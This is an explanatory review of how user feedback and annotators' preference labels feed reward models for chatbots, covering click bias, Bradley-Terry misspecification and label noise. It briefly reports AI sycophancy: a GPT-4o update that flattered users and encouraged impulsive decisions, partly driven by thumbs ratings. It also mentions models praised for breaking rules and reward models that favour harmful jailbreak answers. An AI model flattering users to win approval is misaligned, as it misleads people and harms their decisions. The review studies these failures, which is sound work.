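| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Clicking up, clicking down or doing nothing, after a single answer | The user compares the answer with a hope or a memory that nobody recorded |
| Retry or rephrased question | Keeping the answer or trying for another | The answer may have been bad, or the question badly worded |
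| Copied text | Copying the answer or just reading it | People copy facts and code but rarely small talk |
| Accepted code | Accepting the suggestion or typing on | The user may delete the code a minute later |
| Complaint in the next message | Correcting the chatbot, putting up with the answer or leaving | The complaint may add a wish that the request left out |

Explicit ratings are very rare. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, or about once in 600 conversations. They repeated questions 10,337 times, rephrased them 4,773 times and complained outright 199 times. In another 756 cases, they sent the next message so soon (within 30 seconds for an answer of typical length) that they seemed to have skimmed the answer.

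Professional users also rarely give ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model classified about 8% of turns as expressing positive or negative feeling, with about seven negative turns for every positive one.

### Complaints and thanks inside conversations

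Complaints are also more common than thanks in public collections of chatbot conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the site behind Chatbot Arena. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations, and only nine of those pieces were positive. They attribute this to the fact that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. If so, the ratio of thanks to complaints is a poor measure of how satisfied people are.

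How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. They found feedback in 30 of the second messages. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found that about 82% were neutral and 17% negative. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, which explains part of the difference. But even if every neutral message that followed up on the previous answer counted as feedback, the total for *WildReward* would be only about 30%.

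Software that extracts feedback adds its own errors. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used found 58 of the 101 cases of feedback they had marked. It also identified 76 others, though they consider many of those debatable.

Users can also praise a model for responses it should not give. In the LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were lower in quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who tried to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did.

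A developer might turn a user's complaint into a preference pair by recording the next answer as better than the one the user complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest doing this when a user rephrases a question, assuming that the later answer is better. Liu and colleagues compared such answers using a reward model that could see the complaint. The model scored the later answer higher in only 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. By that measure, the rule would mislabel 42% of the LMSYS pairs, although most of the LMSYS answers came from old and weak models.

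KTO, the training method based on prospect theory, does not need pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues used it to train two small models on praised and criticized answers from the logs. After training, one model scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions. The other model's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and it did worse on a harder benchmark.

### Seeing, responding and approving

A thumbs-up reaches the log only if three things happen:

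P(logged thumbs-up) = P(user saw the answer) × P(user responded, having seen it) × P(response was favourable, given that the user responded)

The share of thumbs-up among all clicks estimates only the last of these probabilities, but the developer wants to know how many of the people who saw the answer were satisfied with it. Suppose 10,000 people receive answer A and another 10,000 receive answer B. Answer A contains an obvious slip that annoyed readers like to report, while answer B rambles and annoyed readers leave without clicking.

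| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who read it | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Satisfied readers | 7,200 (80%) | 5,400 (60%) |
| Thumbs-up (2% of satisfied readers) | 144 | 108 |
| Thumbs-down | 72 (4% of dissatisfied readers) | 18 (0.5% of dissatisfied readers) |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 67% | 86% |

For A, the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.024 and 0.667, which multiply to 1.44%. For B, they are 0.9, 0.014 and 0.857, which multiply to 1.08%. B is the worse answer, but it gets a higher share of thumbs-up (85.7% against 66.7%) because its unhappy readers say nothing. Counting thumbs-up per answer sent would put A first only because satisfied readers click equally often for both answers in this example.

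Silence does not always reverse the order. Among people who click,

odds of thumbs-up = odds of satisfaction × (click rate of satisfied readers / click rate of dissatisfied readers).

If the ratio in brackets is the same for every answer, it adds the same constant to each answer's log-odds, and that constant cancels when the developer subtracts one answer's log-odds from another's. The gaps between answers would then be right even if overall satisfaction looked far too low. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for A and 4 for B, so its effect doesn't cancel.

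Some evidence suggests that dissatisfied users often leave or stay silent. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in the first few weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the following weeks, but the correlation was weak (0.15). Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older set of 100 chatbot conversations that contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback.

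The resulting distortion could be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of feedback was positive but estimated true satisfaction was 83%. If satisfied and dissatisfied users each clicked at a constant rate across all answers, dissatisfied users would have to click about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones to produce this gap. But the 83% comes from a statistical correction, not from surveying users who gave no feedback.

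No correction can recover the share of satisfied users from the clicks alone. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, 12 click thumbs-up and 28 click thumbs-down. These counts would result if 80% of the readers were satisfied, and 1.5% of the satisfied and 14% of the dissatisfied clicked. They would also result if only 30% were satisfied and 4% of each group clicked.

Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by giving their model rough click rates in advance. In simulations based on an AI-scored dataset, the model's quality estimates were then off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 22 to 33 points for versions without these rates and 25 to 43 points for the plain average. They argue that any company can get the rates from its feedback channel. In the example, however, the channel shows 28 thumbs-down and 12 thumbs-up whether dissatisfied readers click nine times as often as satisfied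 ones or equally often. A company would learn more by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

Copied text raises the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy an answer only when they like it and are also disposed to act. Users may therefore like an answer without copying it, especially in casual conversation. The method estimates the probability that a user likes the answer and the probability that the user is disposed to act, using the text of the request and the answer. They prove that the method is unbiased if both estimates are correct.

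Researchers can't confirm that condition from the logs, because they can estimate only the product of the two probabilities. A 10% copying rate could mean that half of users like the answer and a fifth of those copy it, or that a fifth like it and half of those copy it. Wang and colleagues tested the method on copying they simulated from datasets with known ratings, so the tests don't show how well it separates the two probabilities in real logs.

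### Code completion and click models

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a laboratory choice in a deployed product. The researchers built a free extension for a popular code editor that shows programmers two completions from different language models, one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and continuing to type rejects both. Over three months, 1,642 programmers made 11,604 choices, about one for every 390 suggestions, and the researchers used Bradley-Terry to rank the ten models.

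Programmers who accepted a completion took the top one 86% of the time. The order was random, so the top completions can't have been better on average. In a Bradley-Terry model with a term for position, the top position is worth about 1.8 points. Fitting the model without that term would keep the ranking but shrink a one-point gap between two models to about half a point.

Search engines have the same difficulty, since people click the top results partly because they are at the top. Researchers have dealt with it using click models. A simple one is

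P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(result appeals to the user, once seen).

The search engine sometimes swaps results at random to measure how much a result's position affects its clicks. If 30% of users click a page when it is in first place and 12% click it when it is in third, people look at third place 40% as often as first. Each click in third place should then count 2.5 times as much as a click in first.

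The 86% could also arise, as in a click model, if 72% of programmers considered only the top completion and the other 28% compared the two. With equally good completions, the top one would get 72% plus half of 28%, which is 86%. A bottom completion could then never win more than 28% of the time, however good it was. If the top position instead adds a bonus of 1.8 points, a bottom completion that is four points better should win 90% of the time. Chi and colleagues recorded the position of each completion, so their data could help to tell these explanations apart.

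Programmers' decision times somewhat support the click model. They took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. Those who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Similarity did not slow those who chose the top one, which would make sense if many of them never compared the two. Chi and colleagues argue that 6 seconds is too long for an automatic keystroke, but programmers could have spent that time reading only the top completion.

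The longer completions took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either one, so the votes on slow pairs come disproportionately from people who were willing to wait. The faster model in a pair gains no advantage, because the software shows neither completion until both are ready.

Preferences also depended on the task. Of 90 win rates, 28 differed by more than about 17 percentage points between work on websites or servers and work on algorithms. Only six differed that much between Python and other programming languages. Each pair of models received about 260 votes on average, so some of these differences are noise, but a single score per model probably hides real variation between tasks.

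### Menus that depend on the user

Copilot Arena's software chose the models without regard to the programmer's tastes, but many products take users' tastes into account when choosing which options to show. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show how this can create the appearance of a context effect in people whose choices satisfy Luce's axiom.

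In their example, some people choose between a cat and a dog, and others choose from a cat, a dog and a fish. A quarter of people are cat people, who pick a dog a quarter of the time from either menu. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog three-quarters of the time from either menu. Nobody picks the fish. If everyone saw the same menu, people would pick a dog 62.5% of the time. But three-quarters of cat people see the short menu and a quarter see the long one, while for dog people the proportions are reversed. Cat people therefore make up half of those who see the short menu but only a tenth of those who see the long one. As a result, people pick a dog 50% of the time from the short menu and 70% of the time from the long one. Adding the fish seems to make dogs more attractive, which no random utility model allows when the menu people see doesn't depend on their preferences.

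Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a mixture of people who each follow a logit model can produce any pattern of choices if the menus they see depend on their tastes. They also found signs of this in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. A model with context effects fitted the data significantly better than a plain logit, but the advantage disappeared once both models included the travellers' characteristics. In hotel bookings on Expedia, by contrast, context effects remained after similar adjustments.

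A chatbot's retry button creates this kind of menu, because only people who were unhappy with the first answer see another. Suppose a user dislikes 30% of a model's answers, purely by chance, and retries each time. The second answers are no better on average than the first, so the user also likes 70% of them. A developer who counts each liked second answer as a win over the rejected one would wrongly conclude that second answers are much better. Personalization can have a similar effect if the product shows longer answers to people who have liked long answers before.

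One correction is to divide each choice's weight by the probability that this person would see this menu. In the pet example, cat people who saw the long menu get a weight of 4 and dog people a weight of 4/3, which brings the dog's share back to 62.5%. For this to work, the developer has to know everything about the user that influenced both the menu and the choice. Even if a company knows how its software selects answers, it doesn't observe the disappointment that makes someone press retry.

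### Users' reactions and annotators' labels

If other people can predict how users react, the logged reactions are not purely random. Hong and colleagues asked three customer-service professionals to judge sets of 50 answers, half of which had pleased the user and half of which had not. The professionals matched the user's reaction 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on about 17,000 logged reactions reached 77% on a larger set. These figures may overstate how predictable reactions in the raw logs are, because AI models had already filtered the test cases for clear and credible signals.

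When annotators and users disagree, the annotators aren't necessarily right. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analyzed ratings from trained workers who judged results for the Bing search engine. On a 100-point scale, the average rating was almost two points above normal at two in the afternoon and well below normal in the early morning. By comparison, improvements to the search engine usually changed ratings by no more than a few points.

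Users may also know something that annotators don't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. They excluded about half of the complaints because these were useful only to the person who made them, such as someone who asked for a pasta recipe and later mentioned that it should be vegan. On the rest, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

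An AI judge that saw only the request and the two revisions often missed the improvement. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. An annotator who sees only the request might miss the improvement too. These percentages depend on another AI model's decisions about which problems had been fixed, and on real conversations those decisions agreed only weakly with a human checker's (kappa 0.24).

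### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

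OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't estimate how much of the change came from that feedback. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Selective clicking could have contributed, for example if flattered users were especially likely to press thumbs-up. But OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, and the results looked good. Such trials track side-by-side preferences and usage as well as thumbs ratings, so the results suggest that many users did like the agreeable answers at the time. If so, a choice model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model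 was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

### Data that would allow a real test

Ratings of single answers can't test the product rule. Suppose models A, B and C get thumbs-up at odds of 6 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. If a developer treats the ratio of two models' odds as the odds that one beats the other, A beats B at 2 to 1, B beats C at 1.5 to 1 and A beats C at 3 to 1. These figures satisfy the product rule, since 2 × 1.5 = 3, but any other thumbs-up odds would also satisfy it, because the developer calculates all three comparisons from one number per model.

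A real test requires showing users at least two answers at once. The company would have to choose the answers without regard to the user's tastes or earlier reactions, put them in random order and record all the answers it showed, even when the user ignored them. It could also save three answers to a common question, such as how to remove a wine stain, and show each pair to many of the people who ask it. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 84.5% of the time. If the true figure were 80%, about 1,300 choices per pair would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing all three answers to another random group would test for context effects.

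Random display doesn't solve the problem of selective response, because users can still ignore the question. The company could also vary at random how insistently it asks. Some users might see a small button, and others a question they have to answer before continuing, with a "no preference" option. If A's share of the expressed preferences stays the same as the response rate rises from 1% to 60%, selective response is probably not distorting the comparison much. If the share changes, the company shouldn't assume that the few who click the small button have the same preferences as other users.

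## How much a wrong choice model harms the trained AI

People's choices can depart from a choice model without much harm to the AI trained on their feedback. The case for keeping the Bradley-Terry model depends on this claim. Researchers have examined the claim by proving how far an error in the choice model can spread, and by training AI models on labels with known faults.

### From errors about people to errors about their goals

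Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how a slightly wrong model of a demonstrator affects the reward a developer infers from demonstrations. Their worst-case theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a joystick. It shows that, for any set of recorded actions, a hypothetical person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes but have a true reward far from the inferred one. This person is more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the recorded actions, but no more likely than it predicts to take actions very close to them. Real people are unlikely to behave this way.

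Their more hopeful theorem rules out such people by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards. For example, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where the divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, and c measures how strongly those actions depend on the reward. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error, so better models of people should give better rewards. Hong and colleagues also show that the assumption can fail in a simple navigation task.

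In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. Researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position using models of the player that ranged from near-optimal to the imitation network itself. The closer the model was to the network, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the pad's position, and a reward for chatbot answers depends on far more.

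In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. A developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best behaviour if people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their mistakes otherwise follow. This supports the simple model, but only for finding the best behaviour. To rank all possible behaviours correctly, the developer can be wrong only about β.

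Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and people choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Fitting the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so the best action still ranks first. But these values can rank whole systems wrongly. A system that always takes the middle action averages 1 point, while one that takes the best action 55% of the time and the worst 45% averages 1.1. Their inferred averages are 1.10 and 0.99, so the developer would pick the wrong system. This matters because RLHF usually limits how far training can move a language model from its starting point, so the best possible behaviour may be out of reach, leaving only imperfect ones to choose from.

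Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong assumption about how people discount the future. If someone takes 10 points today over 15 next week, a developer who assumes that they don't discount will infer that the 10-point prize is worth more than the 15-point one.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a later paper by Skalse and Abate, concludes that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. It also criticizes the way Hong and colleagues measure those reward errors. By their measure, multiplying every reward by 100 counts as a large error even though it leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, and reversing the sign of very small rewards counts as a small error even though it reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only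 when the rankings match.

The two groups disagree partly because Hong and colleagues assume that people's behaviour is smooth and that the data identify a single reward, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds without those assumptions. Neither group estimates how large the error is for people who judge or write chatbot answers.

### Near-certain preferences

For pairwise labels, the product rule can magnify small errors when preferences are nearly unanimous, as *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows. Suppose annotators have compared answers A and B only with a terrible answer, C. B beats C 98% of the time, or at odds of 49 to one.

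If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the odds are 49.3 to one, and Bradley-Terry predicts that A and B are almost evenly matched. If that rate rises to 99.99%, the odds become 9,999 to one, and the model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. (The paper gives this figure as about 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) A two-point difference in one comparison therefore changes the prediction for another by almost fifty points. A hundred labels would often fail to reveal the difference, because an answer that wins 98% of the time has a 13% chance of winning all hundred comparisons.

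Xu and Kankanhalli looked for this effect by using DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of the examples, the second beat the third at rates from 0% to 100%, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preference from one extreme to the other. But some of these jumps happened where the theory doesn't predict them, perhaps because of the model's existing biases or difficulties in training. A developer can avoid the problem in the example by having annotators compare A and B directly.

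### What pooled labels reward

Pooling can cause a larger error that more labels won't fix. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that when all pairs of options are equally common, Bradley-Terry fitted to such labels ranks options by total wins, as the Borda count does. The Borda count is a voting rule that ignores how much each voter cares.

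They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers for three possible answers.

| Answer | Benefit to high-income students (80%) | Benefit to low-income students (20%) | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
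|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Interview tips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Pell Grant advice | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 20% |

Every student labels honestly and without error, yet the reward model ranks the answer with the highest average benefit last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited data. The order is correct in some cases, for example if hidden context adds independent noise with the same bell-shaped spread to every answer's value. It goes wrong when a few people care a great deal about one answer. Developers might not want to aim for the highest average, however, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving the most weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

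They also found that pooling did harm with real human labels. Anthropic's dataset combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the answer that annotators found more helpful |
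|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The annotators had followed their instructions, but the combined reward model had no information about which instructions applied to a given label. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the harmful choices to 13.4% by giving each answer a range of possible scores and judging it by the low end of the range. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2% with this method. They did not train a chatbot on any of these scores, so the experiment shows harm only in the reward model.

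### Labels flipped at random

Several experiments measure harm by deliberately reversing labels. Wu, whose participants seldom reported that an answer had been swapped, also trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The reward models were built on either DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, or Gemma 2 2B, which is more than 20 times larger.

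Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the preferred answer above the other. Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy on unaltered test labels changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, accuracy fell by 17.4 points and was no better than chance.

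A reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily damage, although Wu interprets it as damage that accuracy doesn't reflect. If annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly and 16.3% of labels are then flipped, the best-fitting gap for a pair that is truly two points apart is only 1.1 points, but the better answer still scores higher. The main drawback is that the developer needs about 2.2 times as many labels to determine which of two closely matched answers people prefer.

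Other results give better reasons to distrust accuracy. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the reward model changed its preferred answer on 11% of test pairs. Nearly as many of these changes agreed with the test labels as disagreed, so accuracy barely changed. With 30% flipped, the correlation between score and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports a test that randomized labels recording which of two preferences is stronger. One of its training methods then produced answers that won less often, though its test accuracy rose slightly.

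Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels scored that pick. With no flipped labels, selection raised this second score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, although the scores the damaged reward models gave their own picks kept rising with the number of answers.

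The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer was better. The judge was one of Wu's own reward models, so the test measures how far the other models departed from it rather than what people would think of the chosen answers. Wu did not run reinforcement learning, which might have increased the damage.

If a developer knows how often random flips occur, they can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss for labels that are wrong with probability ε:

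corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 20%, the formula multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. If 80% of the labels are right and 20% are wrong, the terms for the wrong label cancel on average, which leaves the loss that correct labels would have given. At ε = 50%, the formula divides by zero.

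### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Experiments with randomly flipped labels can't show how much harm systematic errors do. When annotators rely on a shared cue such as length, they can change which answer most labels favor, even if few labels are wrong. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, flipping 20% of the labels at random still leaves 56% favoring the short answer. If instead 20% of annotators always pick the long answer, only 12% of the labels change, but the short answer's share falls to 48%. The corrected loss can't help, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions.

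In one test of systematic error, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest, instead of choosing labels at random. Flipping the small-margin pairs almost destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the preferred answer changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

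This result is surprising because a label that contradicts a clear preference has the most influence in Bradley-Terry training, so one might expect flipping the clear pairs to do more harm. The experiment should be repeated before developers rely on it, but it shows that the same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. Real annotators also wouldn't get every close pair wrong, since they would be right about half the time if they guessed.

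The main departures from Bradley-Terry in human data are systematic, because position effects, a preference for headings, pooled instructions and selective clicking each push labels in a particular direction. Evidence that reward models withstand random label flips is therefore weak evidence that they withstand these effects.

### Strength of preference

Even when Bradley-Terry predicts choices correctly, a developer can go wrong by treating its score gaps as a measure of importance. To test how well the gaps match what people say, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. The annotators reported that this question added 6% to 10% to the time per pair.

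The researchers then trained one language model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, using DPO. On new pairs, the gaps learned from the amounts predicted what people said they would pay with 56% less squared error. Some of this advantage may come from the units, since Bradley-Terry scores aren't in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts cluster more tightly around zero than they would under a logistic curve, and treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weaker, because Bradley-Terry describes how choices vary for one pair, not how score gaps are spread across different pairs.

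A small experiment tested the consequences more directly by asking annotators which of two systems they preferred overall. The systems differed on only three prompts, which made this judgement practical. In 401 such cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred system 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices. Training on choices counts wins, so it failed when one important improvement outweighed two trivial ones.

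The benefit was less certain for full chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model each way.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

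Training on the amounts annotators said they would pay seems to have shifted effort from style to substance, but neither model did much better than chance at favouring the preferred answer overall. The annotators never had to pay these amounts, and people often overstate in surveys what they would do in practice.

### Training on human and simulated labels

Much research on learning from preferences uses simulated annotators who always choose the option with the higher true reward. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared these annotators with people, and also compared the behaviour that resulted from training on each one's labels. They taught a two-legged figure in a physics simulator to stand, walk and run. In ten rounds of feedback, either people or a simulated annotator chose the better of two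 clips. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry reward model for both sets of labels.

The table shows performance on the task's true reward, where 1 matches a figure trained on that reward directly.

| Task | Up to the last round: human labels | Up to the last round: simulated labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: simulated labels |
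|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The labels were about equally useful until the last round, when the figures trained on human labels did worse. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to pick the better clip once both looked nearly right. In their example, a figure trained to walk using human labels was actually running, since both feet left the ground.

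Random mistakes by individuals probably don't explain much of the difference. If each of 50 people picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. Using only the pairs people agreed on most didn't meaningfully improve performance. More likely, people shared an idea of good standing or walking that didn't match the formula. The comparison favours the simulated labels because they came from the same formula used to measure the results.

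Human labels also gave better results than the formula's simulated labels at first. In the opening round, when both sets of labels covered the same clips of almost random movement, 20,000 further steps of training on human labels gave scores of 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for simulated labels. A researcher who tested a new training method only on simulated labels could therefore overestimate or underestimate it, depending on how far training had gone.

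### From annotators to a deployed model

No published study appears to have measured a specific departure from a choice model in human annotators and traced its effect to a deployed AI. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the effects of changes in annotators' state while they work may persist through reward modelling and later training, and proposes an audit that would help test this hypothesis. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the closest real case, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of users' ratings.

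A developer could run such a study by randomly assigning annotators to two versions of a form, for example one that asks which answer is better and another that first asks them to check the facts. The developer would train a separate reward model and chatbot on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Users who had seen neither form would then compare the two chatbots' answers. If the labels differed but users couldn't tell the chatbots apart, the departure would matter little in practice.
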